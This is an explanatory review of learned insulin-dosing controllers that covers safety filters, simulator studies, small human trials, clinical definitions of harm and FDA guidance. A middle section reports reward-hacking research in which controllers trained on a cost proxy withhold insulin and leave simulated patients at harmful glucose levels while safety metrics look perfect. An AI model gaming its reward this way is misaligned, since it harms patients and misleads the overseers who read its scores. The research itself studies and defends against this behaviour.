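Kwon and colleagues define a low event as glucose below 70 mg/dL and a high event as glucose above 180, but they don't explain what the percentages are percentages of. They can't all be shares of time, because time in range and the two kinds of event would add up to 100%. The totals are 94.5% for CPO without the filter and 79% for PCPO. The percentages are useful for comparing controllers, but not for checking them against clinical goals.

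Episodes end early if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, as in Frost and colleagues' trial, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. A reader therefore can't tell whether these events, which would kill a patient, occurred without the filter, or whether the filter prevented any of them.

Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler filter with fixed rules and no forecasts. It gives carbohydrate when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and pushes the controller to give a correction when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is still active. With PPO-Lag, this filter raised high events from 2.0% to 14.2% and the risk index from 5.5 to 9.4, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that such rules trade one danger for another. That is fair, but many doctors would accept more highs in exchange for fewer lows, because lows are the acute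 risk. With all eight algorithms, the simple rules left fewer low events than the forecasting filter did (1.8% compared with 5.5% for CPO, for instance). Choosing between the two filters would require knowing how deep the remaining lows were.

### Judging the controller and its filter together

The filter intervened in 28 to 34% of decisions with the seven algorithms that had learned to control glucose. It therefore acts more like a second controller than an emergency brake, and a failure rate measured without it would not describe the system people intend to use. The filter can't be rated separately either, because it mostly chooses among the controller's proposals. PCPO's proposals were poor, and time in range stayed at 35% even with the filter.

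The two parts can also fail together because they depend on the same sensor. If the sensor reads 150 when glucose is actually 55, the controller doses for a glucose of 150, the forecast starts from the wrong value, and the rescue rule never applies. Kwon and colleagues' simulator includes sensor noise and short dropouts, but they didn't test a fault of this size.

Rescue carbohydrate works only if the patient eats it, and the main tests assume that the patient follows every recommendation, at any hour. In a further test, patients accepted only half of the recommendations, and PPO-Lag's gain from the filter, over all diabetes settings, fell only from 5.6 points to 5.0. These results are somewhat flattering, because Kwon and colleagues picked the penalty with the best time in range for each. Khamesian and colleagues found that their system's advice resembled patients' own habits, which might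 make people more willing to follow it. But the greater danger is that the patient is asleep. If patients had an independent 50% chance of accepting each recommendation, they would miss six in a row, or half an hour of advice, less than 2% of the time, whereas a patient who sleeps through the alarm misses every one.

Kwon and colleagues trained the forecaster on glucose curves from the same simulator they used for testing. The test patients have new parameters, but their glucose follows the same kind of equations as the training data. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. A fairer simulated test would train the forecaster on one model of the body, run the whole system on a different one, and report failure rates for the controller with and without its filter.

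## Controllers rewarded for saving money: the glucose simulator in research on reward hacking

Nearly all of the controllers described so far had a reward meant to keep glucose at healthy levels. AI safety researchers have used the same simulator to study what happens when the reward measures something else. "Reward hacking" is when a system scores well on the measure it is trained on (the "proxy" reward) while doing badly at what its designers wanted (the "true" reward).

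*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example from simulated traffic in which the designers want short commutes but reward a high average speed. Small networks learn to merge a self-driving car from a ramp onto the highway, while larger ones learn to stop the car on the ramp. This leaves its passengers stuck but lets the many cars on the highway go faster.

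### A safer controller that costs more

Pan and colleagues created nine mismatched pairs of rewards in four simulated tasks, including Fox and colleagues' glucose task. There, the controller trained on a glucose risk measure, and the researchers then judged it by the expected cost of treatment, meaning insulin plus hospital visits. Their reasoning was that a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. (Later papers use the same task with the roles reversed, so that cost is the proxy and health risk the true reward.)

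Pan and colleagues varied the controllers' capability by changing the size of their neural networks. Larger networks improved the proxy by further reducing the risk of low glucose, but they gave more insulin. With an emergency visit for low glucose priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, their treatment cost more overall, which made the true reward worse.

These prices imply that the larger networks used more than 4,200 extra units of insulin for each emergency visit they avoided (1,350 / 0.32 ≈ 4,219). That is over three months' supply for someone who takes 40 units a day. If insulin were a tenth of the price, the break-even point would be about 42,000 units, and the larger networks might have cost less. Most doctors would probably prefer the larger networks anyway, so this is a weak example of a controller going wrong.

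The true reward fell gradually in the glucose task. In four of the other eight pairs it dropped suddenly once the networks reached a certain size, as with the car on the ramp. Pan and colleagues also found that the two glucose rewards were positively correlated, so a designer would not have found the problem by checking whether they usually agreed.

### Rewarding low cost

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used cost as the proxy reward and health risk as the true reward, which is much closer to what people usually fear from reward hacking. They also proposed a formal definition of reward hacking that starts from a "base" controller that already behaves acceptably. For glucose, this was a network trained to copy a PID controller.

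Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a controller trained on a reasonable proxy gets a lower true reward than the base controller. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and doses that occur under the base controller. This condition excludes rewards that were never sensible.

Cost probably passes the first test because a PID controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so the expensive moments tend to be the unhealthy ones. A controller that stops giving insulin breaks this link, because glucose is then high while treatment is cheap. Pan and colleagues give a price only for hospital visits caused by low glucose. If those are the only visits included in the cost, giving no insulin is the cheapest treatment.

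The table shows the simulator results. The totals are medians over five training runs. I divided them by 5,760 steps, the length of a 20-day episode in the same environment (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*).

| Controller | True reward, total | Average risk per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −43,400 | 7.5 |
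| Trained on cost, kept close to the base in situations and doses | −47,600 | 8.3 |
| Base | −72,600 | 12.6 |
| Trained on cost, kept close to the base in doses only | −74,800 | 13.0 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599,000 | 104.0 |

The averages near the top are similar to the median risks of 6.5 to 8.9 that Fox and colleagues found, which suggests the division is right. A patient whose glucose stayed at about 590 mg/dL for 20 days would average 104. The controller trained on cost alone started as a copy of the base controller, so a safe starting point didn't prevent this.

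### Staying close to a safe controller

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the base controller. Training then maximises

proxy reward − λ · √χ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² (chi-squared) measures the difference. To calculate χ², divide how often each combination of situation and dose occurs under the new controller by how often it occurs under the base controller, average this ratio over the new controller's experience, and subtract 1.

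Suppose glucose is above 300 mg/dL for 1% of the time under the base controller and 20% under the new one. Counting only time above and below 300, χ² is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.81 − 1, or about 3.6. If the new controller's share rises to 50%, χ² rises to about 24. The more common KL divergence, which uses the logarithm of the ratio, rises only from 0.4 to 1.6. It therefore does less to discourage behaviour that is very rare under the base controller.

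Comparing only the doses that the two controllers would give in the same situation worked badly here, although it is simpler. If a controller gives a quarter less than a background dose of 1 unit an hour, the difference is only about 0.02 units per five-minute step, but it adds up to 6 units a day. In someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit, those 6 units would have lowered glucose by 240 mg/dL. Laidlaw and colleagues show a controller that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base controller and leaves glucose far outside the healthy range.

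When the penalty applied to situations and doses together, training on cost closed 86% of the gap between the base controller and one trained on the true reward. The controller presumably saved money partly by avoiding the low-glucose episodes that lead to hospital visits, which also improved its health score.

That result uses the best of seven values of λ, chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. Only three of the seven beat the base controller. The weakest penalty gave a total of −164,000, and the strongest gave −113,300. The second figure is surprising because a very strong penalty should reproduce the base controller. Unstable training may be the reason, since results at that setting varied a lot between training runs.

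### Two later attempts

Staying close to a base controller helps less when that controller is poor. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used one that had learned from only a handful of PID demonstrations, and tried to repair the reward itself. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a controller on the current reward, which at first is cost alone.
2. Run both this controller and the base controller, and ask which of two records is better, for 1,521 pairs.
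3. Train a network to add a correction to the cost reward so that it agrees with the answers.
4. Start again with the corrected reward.

Training keeps the correction small where the cost reward already ranks a pair of records correctly, and otherwise mainly lowers the reward of the worse record. On the glucose task, the method beat the base controller and all the alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, including the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. But when they trained a controller on the repaired reward for longer, its results eventually got worse, which suggests that the reward still had flaws it could exploit.

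A program, not a doctor, compared the records. It generated its answers from the true reward, with some randomness, and gave each time step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. Each record covered almost a week, but about 94% of the weight fell on the first day, so a patient's death on the third day would hardly have affected the answer.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) take a more pessimistic approach. They assume only that the true reward has a certain correlation with the proxy, set at 0.9 for glucose, and train the controller to do as well as possible under the worst reward with that correlation. Their controllers did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true reward.

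The method depends on a second network that estimates how much more often a situation occurs under the new controller than under the base. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained this network too little, so they trained their own for longer. In the glucose task, their network still flagged no situation as new. They acknowledge that it may have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a glucose level that ends an episode should be very rare under a good base controller.

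### Three weeks at 300 mg/dL

None of the four papers includes early terminations among its main results, and counting them could still miss the harm that a cost-saving controller does.

Suppose a patient needs 24 units of background insulin a day and the controller gives 16. Blood glucose rises to, say, 300 mg/dL and levels off there because glucose is now leaving the blood as fast as it enters, partly through the kidneys, which pass more into the urine. The controller saves 8 units a day, worth $2.56, or about $51 over 20 days.

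Meals push glucose above 300 for a few hours, but it would have to double from there to reach a limit of 600 and more than triple to reach 1,000. The episode therefore runs to its planned end and counts as a success. A longer episode would end the same way, because glucose has settled. Running more episodes makes the result look better. After 9,000 without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.03%, even though every patient had spent weeks at a harmful level.

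Time below range would also be zero, so the two measures that people most often read as safety measures would both be perfect. Time in range would be close to zero, which would reveal the problem immediately. The glucose risk function would reveal it too, because it gives 300 mg/dL a score of 30 per step, or about 173,000 over 20 days. That is more than twice the base controller's total, so this would count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

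Their own controller trained on cost alone may be a more extreme case. Its average risk corresponds to about 590 mg/dL, just under the limit of 600 that Frost and colleagues used and far under 1,000. Some of its episodes could still have crossed 1,000. But even if every episode had ended at that level, where the risk is 191 per step, reaching a total risk of 599,000 would have taken at least 11 days (not counting any special penalty for ending early). On Fox and colleagues' final test, which has no upper limit, its failure rate would very probably have been zero.

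A penalty for crossing the upper glucose limit would not remove the incentive to save on insulin. A controller rewarded for saving money would then earn the most reward by giving just enough insulin to keep glucose below the limit.

### How true is the true reward?

The true reward in the three later papers is a formula, which Liu, Sun and Zheng identify as the glucose risk function that Fox and colleagues used for training. The experiments did not measure hospital admissions, ketoacidosis or eye damage, so the improvement from −72,600 to −47,600 is evidence of better simulated glucose but can't be converted into a number of emergencies avoided.

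Researchers also choose which formula counts as the true reward. Pan and colleagues judged controllers by cost, and by that standard a controller that withholds insulin to save money could be excellent. Laidlaw and colleagues judged by risk and found the same behaviour disastrous. Few people would prefer the cost standard here, but simulator results can't show which standard is right.

The true reward may also bring back the incentive to end episodes early. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' version of the task, every step after a simulated patient's death gets a reward of zero, the highest a step can get. A controller that killed its patient with an overdose on the first morning would lose about 1,000 points, while the best controller in Laidlaw and colleagues' table lost 43,400 over 20 days. The fatal controller would therefore have the highest true reward, unless the program also subtracts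 a large penalty for the death.

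## Learned controllers in people, and what clinical trials count as harm

Very few learned controllers have given insulin to a person. Of the 50 offline-learning studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three included a human trial. In these trials, one controller adjusted insulin in type 2 diabetes, one controlled a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, and one guided a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. Neither of the two controllers for type 1 diabetes in the review had a human trial.

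*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes the insulin trial, which had 16 participants. Their average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and nobody had severe low glucose or high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of ketones). The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from closer medical attention. People with type 2 diabetes also still make some insulin, which gives them some protection against ketoacidosis.

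Frost and colleagues counted only offline reinforcement learning, so their total leaves out two trials in which neural networks controlled the insulin pumps of people with type 1 diabetes. Both networks had learned by copying a conventional controller.

### Networks that copy a conventional controller

To build the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, researchers at the University of Virginia ran a model predictive controller for about 4.5 million simulated days and trained a neural network to give the same doses. The network calculates a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original controller, which matters in a pump with a weak processor.

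In a study described in *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2024), 15 adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel. The results below come from *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven randomised trials.

| | Network | Original controller |
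|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below range | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Mean glucose, mg/dL | 130 | 132 |
| Glucose variability | 29.3% | 29.1% |

There were no adverse events. The trial met the success criteria its researchers had set in advance, but it was too small to establish formally that the network is no worse than the original.

When both algorithms received the same inputs, their insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. Over 20 hours that adds up to at most 0.6 units, enough to change glucose by about 25 mg/dL in someone whose glucose falls by 40 mg/dL per unit. But a small average can hide a rare large error. The differences over all 15 sessions total about 9 units, so a network that matched the original exactly except for one 9-unit overdose would have the same average. No participant received an overdose like that, but 300 hours is a short time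 to look for a rare error.

Behavioural cloning, which learns by copying recorded doses, was the least safe method in Frost and colleagues' simulated trial. The Virginia network had about 65 times as much simulated experience to learn from. Its doses were probably also easier to copy, because they came from a model predictive controller, which normally gives the same dose in the same situation, whereas Frost and colleagues used a stand-in clinician whose doses were partly random.

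*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a longer trial of a much smaller network. Six adults spent one week on their usual commercial system and one week at home on AIDANET, a system that can run without meal announcements, while staff monitored them remotely. Time in range rose from 63.3% to 66.4%, and time below range rose from 0.9% to 1.6%, or from 13 to 23 minutes a day. With six people, either change could be due to chance. Nobody had a serious adverse event.

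Rodrigues and colleagues add that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of what the original algorithm would have given, and that none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If the system doses every five minutes, the other 1% is about three doses a day, and their size matters more for safety than the accuracy of the other 285.

These trials support the idea that a network can replace the calculations of a controller that already works. They are weak evidence about controllers like those of Fox and colleagues, which learned their own dosing rules from a reward. Boris Kovatchev, who led the Virginia work, hopes that such networks will learn from the person using them. Once a network has learned from its user, its earlier similarity to a trusted controller would no longer be evidence that its doses are safe.

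### Reinforcement learning as one part of a system

The Virginia researchers have also started testing reinforcement learning, but only for one feature of AIDANET, called bolus priming, which gives some insulin early when glucose seems to be rising after a meal. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a randomised comparison of AIDANET with and without a version of this feature trained by reinforcement learning.

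BiotechHunter's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a plan for 16 people to spend 18 hours on each version in a hotel between February and July 2025. The University of Virginia's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) credits "recent FDA approval" for the trial, but the FDA had only given permission to test the device on people.

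The registry entries give the trial's design but no results. A larger trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, is due to finish in April 2027. It lists 50 participants, who will each spend four weeks on the AI version. The plan for a second trial is weak evidence that the first didn't go badly.

Mistakes by reinforcement learning do less harm when it controls only one feature. If it gives an unnecessary priming dose, the rest of the system can cut background insulin, although it can't remove the insulin already delivered.

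Reinforcement learning has had longer trials in advisers, which leave the person to decide how much to inject. *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) reports a 16-week test of one in 15 adults who use injections. That is about 4.6 patient-years, far more than in any of the finished pump trials above. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar adviser. Its developers have tested it only on virtual patients, and consider the results good enough to justify a first human trial.

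The safety record of a system that recommends insulin doses depends partly on whether people follow its advice. In a trial of ABC4D, a bolus calculator that learns from past meals, people accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary calculator. They also tended to reduce ABC4D's doses by more. The trial found no benefit for glucose control, and it can't show what would have happened if everyone had taken every recommended dose.

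People can also change a controller's recommended doses in a closed-loop trial. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* reports a test of a system that uses AI to detect meals and recommend insulin for them. When it correctly detected a meal, participants or staff changed the recommended dose 54.5% of the time. The changes were small, averaging 0.35 units, and only one was a reduction, of 1.5 units. Still, people discussed whether the changes were safe before the pump delivered the insulin, and nobody does that for a virtual patient.

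### What a trial without severe events can rule out

The rule of three also applies to event rates over time. If nobody has a severe event in T patient-years, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per year. The table applies this to the trials of pump controllers, assuming no severe events in the two bolus-priming trials.

| Trial | Participants | Time each spends on the learned version | Total | Highest rate a clean record leaves possible |
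|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | 15 | 20 hours | 12.5 days | 88 per person per year |
| AIDANET, miniature network | 6 | 7 days | 42 days | 26 per person per year |
| Bolus priming, first trial | 16 | 18 hours | 12 days | 91 per person per year |
| Bolus priming, second trial | 50 | 4 weeks | 3.8 years | 0.8 per person per year |

So the hotel trial of the first network could not have ruled out a rate of one severe event every four days. Such a rate is very unlikely because the network closely followed a controller with a good record, but the absence of events in the trial does not establish this. Even the 50-person trial would not rule out a rate of 78 severe events per 100 patient-years.

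The network behaved like the original for 20 hours in people who already used automated systems and had staff nearby. That is a better summary than the opening of the Medical Xpress report, which calls the network safe.

Longer trials do record severe events, but too few to compare treatments. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, a review of randomised trials, lists two serious adverse events in a trial of an adaptive bolus adviser called PEPPER. Both happened while participants were using the ordinary calculator, and one was a severe low at night. Two events are too few to show that PEPPER prevents severe lows, because if both treatments were equally safe, both events would still happen with the ordinary calculator a quarter of the time.

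### Simulated and observed time in range

Time in range is much easier to compare between simulations and people, because every hour of data contributes to it. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) compares two simulated systems with a six-month clinical trial. Both kept glucose in range for longer than the trial's treatment did. The system that used a basal-bolus rule with the UVA/Padova simulator had the result closer to that of the trial, which used a similar dosing method.

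The other used the open-source OpenAPS controller with a different simulator and kept glucose in range 93.49% of the time. The paper attributes this to the controller, but the simulator probably explains some of it, since real adults on an open-source system spent 66 to 69% of the time in range in the trial that Lal and colleagues describe. The people, meals and software differed, so the gap of about 25 percentage points doesn't measure the simulator's error, but it is large enough to make a simulated figure above 90% look doubtful as a forecast for real patients.

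A fair comparison would use the same controller and the same meals for virtual patients and for people. Even then, according to the testbed paper, nobody could compare the two glucose curves step by step, because one different dose changes every later reading.

### How low glucose injures and kills

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose and stores very little of it, but it usually recovers from a severe low when glucose rises again. Lasting damage requires a longer low. In a 2007 review of hypoglycaemia and brain death, the physician Philip Cryer cites experiments in which monkeys regularly suffered brain damage only after five or six hours with blood glucose below 20 mg/dL, and an average of 13 mg/dL over that time.

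Harm therefore depends on both how far glucose falls and how long it stays low, but a failure limit measures only how far it falls. In the tests of Fox and colleagues and Emerson and colleagues, a virtual patient could spend six hours at 13 mg/dL and pass, but would fail after a single step at 4 mg/dL, even if glucose would have recovered in the next ten minutes.

Low glucose can also kill people without this kind of brain damage. It triggers a surge of adrenaline and lowers potassium in the blood, and both can disturb the heart's rhythm. In 2010, Tanenberg and colleagues published the case of a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who died in bed while wearing an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. The sensor recorded values below 30 mg/dL around the time of death. His death would have counted as a failure under a limit of 40 mg/dL, but probably not under a limit of 5 or 10.

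Clinical trials use a definition of harm with no glucose value in it. The American Diabetes Association defines severe hypoglycaemia as an event in which someone's mental or physical state has changed so much that they need another person's help to treat it. A driver who becomes confused at 50 mg/dL and has to be given sugar by a passenger has had a severe event. Someone who notices a reading of 38 and drinks a glass of juice has not. (The definition is awkward for small children, who need help with every low, so studies of children often look for seizures or coma.)

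Researchers can't apply this definition in a simulator, because virtual patients don't become confused and have nobody to help them. At best, they could estimate how likely a person is to need help, given how low their glucose is and how long it stays there. That likelihood varies a great deal between people. For example, someone who has had frequent lows may feel no warning symptoms until they can no longer treat themselves.

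### Ketoacidosis without extreme glucose

Severe harm from too little insulin is even harder to detect from glucose. Without enough insulin, the body breaks down fat, and the liver turns it into ketones. An international consensus from 2024 sets three conditions for diagnosing diabetic ketoacidosis:

- The person has a glucose level of at least 200 mg/dL or is already known to have diabetes.
- Ketones are high, for example at least 3 mmol/L of beta-hydroxybutyrate in the blood.
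- The blood is too acidic, with a pH below 7.3 or bicarbonate below 18 mmol/L.

Everyone in a trial of insulin controllers already has diabetes, which meets the first condition for diagnosing ketoacidosis at any glucose level. Glucose is usually high during ketoacidosis, but often well below 600 mg/dL. A pump user can develop ketoacidosis within hours if the tube blocks or comes loose, because pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin and leave no long-acting supply in the body.

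The table compares the simulated limits with these definitions.

| Limit, mg/dL | Harm it misses | Crossings that may not be severe events |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 or 10 | Nearly all severe lows, including many seizures and some deaths | Almost none in a real person, but some virtual patients get there only because they can't eat |
| Below 40 | Severe lows between 40 and 70 | Lows that people treat themselves |
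| Above 600 | Much ketoacidosis | Few, since a reading this high needs urgent care |
| Above 1,000 | Nearly all ketoacidosis | Almost none |

The extreme limits mostly err by missing harm. A limit of 40 misses some severe events and also counts episodes that aren't severe, so its count could come close to the number of severe events by luck. A limit of 200 catches far more of the periods in which ketoacidosis might develop, but ordinary rises after meals outnumber them in the count.

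Researchers would have to add ketones to the simulator to count ketoacidosis properly. Until then, they could report how long each virtual patient went with almost no active insulin. This would flag a controller that withholds insulin for a day, regardless of glucose levels.

### Rates with commercial systems

The best recent figures come from a 2025 study by Beate Karges and colleagues, which used a diabetes registry covering Germany and some neighbouring countries. The study included nearly 14,000 people aged 2 to 20. About half used a commercial closed-loop system, and the others used a pump and a sensor without automatic dosing.

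| Events per 100 patient-years | Closed loop | Pump and sensor only |
|---|---|---|
| Severe hypoglycaemia | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Hypoglycaemic coma | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.7 | 1.0 |

People on closed-loop systems spent more time in range, 64% compared with 52%, but had nearly twice the rate of ketoacidosis. Both differences are statistically significant, while the difference in severe hypoglycaemia could be chance. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. One plausible cause of the extra ketoacidosis is a blocked or loose tube. The controller keeps increasing the dose as glucose rises, but none of the insulin reaches the user, who may trust the system to deal with the problem. An ordinary simulation can't reproduce this, because the simulated pump always delivers the dose.

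Rates also depend on who is in the study and how researchers collect the events. Graham and colleagues (2024) surveyed users of Tandem's Control-IQ system in the United States and found about 10 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia per 100 patient-years in adults. By contrast, *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis over six months in children and adolescents using a system that adapts to its user.

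Simulated failure rates can't be compared directly with these numbers. Fox and colleagues' transferred controllers failed 8.1 times per 100 patient-years, which looks similar to 5.6 or 10, but each failure was a fall in glucose below 5 mg/dL, while most of the registry's severe lows didn't cause a coma. The simulator's gaps, such as patients who never eat to correct a low, also cause extra failures for some controllers and leave out failures for others, so no single factor would convert the simulated rate into a real one.

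Registries and simulations also count events differently. A registry can record several severe events in one person in a year, and people who have had one are more likely to have another. A simulated episode stops at the first failure, and the next episode starts with the patient in good health.

A more useful comparison would run a commercial controller and a learned one in the same simulated test. If the commercial controller failed 4 times per 100 patient-years and the learned one 40 times, there would be good reason to keep the learned one away from people, even though neither number predicts a real rate. If the learned one failed less often, the result would be harder to interpret, because that controller may have trained in the same simulator.

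### What the FDA asks for

The FDA has had a category for automated dosing software since 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ. It calls such software an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", meaning that it can work with separately approved pumps and sensors. The category comes with special controls, which are legal requirements for every device in it. Among other things, a manufacturer must:

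- provide clinical data that represent the people who will use the device and the situations they will use it in
- show in a study of users that they can operate it safely
- show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the pump or sensor
- make sure that the device keeps a record of critical events.

The FDA can also require a manufacturer to collect data after the device goes on sale, to look for rare adverse events. This is sensible because, as the arithmetic above shows, a trial before approval will seldom be large enough to measure them.

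None of these requirements includes a maximum failure rate, in simulation or in real use. The FDA decides case by case whether a device's clinical performance is appropriate. But it does set a numerical standard for the glucose sensors that supply readings to such controllers. A manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL are within 15 mg/dL of the true value. A sensor study produces thousands of readings in a few days, so a manufacturer can test whether a sensor meets that standard. Testing a controller against a limit such as 5 severe lows per 100 patient-years would require a far larger study, and the result would depend heavily on who took part.

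In November 2023, the FDA published guidance on the credibility of computer models, which applies to evidence from simulation. Under this guidance, developers should state the question they want the model to answer and exactly how they will use it. They should then assess how much the decision relies on the model and how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The model needs stronger evidence as the combination of these two factors increases. Using a simulator to choose settings for a supervised trial would need much less support than using it in place of a trial. There is no failure rate in this guidance either.

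It applies to models built from physical or biological equations, such as the UVA/Padova simulator, and not to models learned purely from data. A learned controller therefore falls under separate guidance on AI-enabled devices. The January 2025 draft of that guidance recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. The draft sets no failure rate for insulin dosing.

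In December 2024, the FDA finalized guidance on AI that changes after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that specifies which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include changes that software makes automatically, so in principle it could cover a controller that keeps learning from its wearer, the case Emerson and colleagues had in mind when they tested final weights. The manufacturer would have to propose its own pass mark for each new version, which could include a simulated failure rate.
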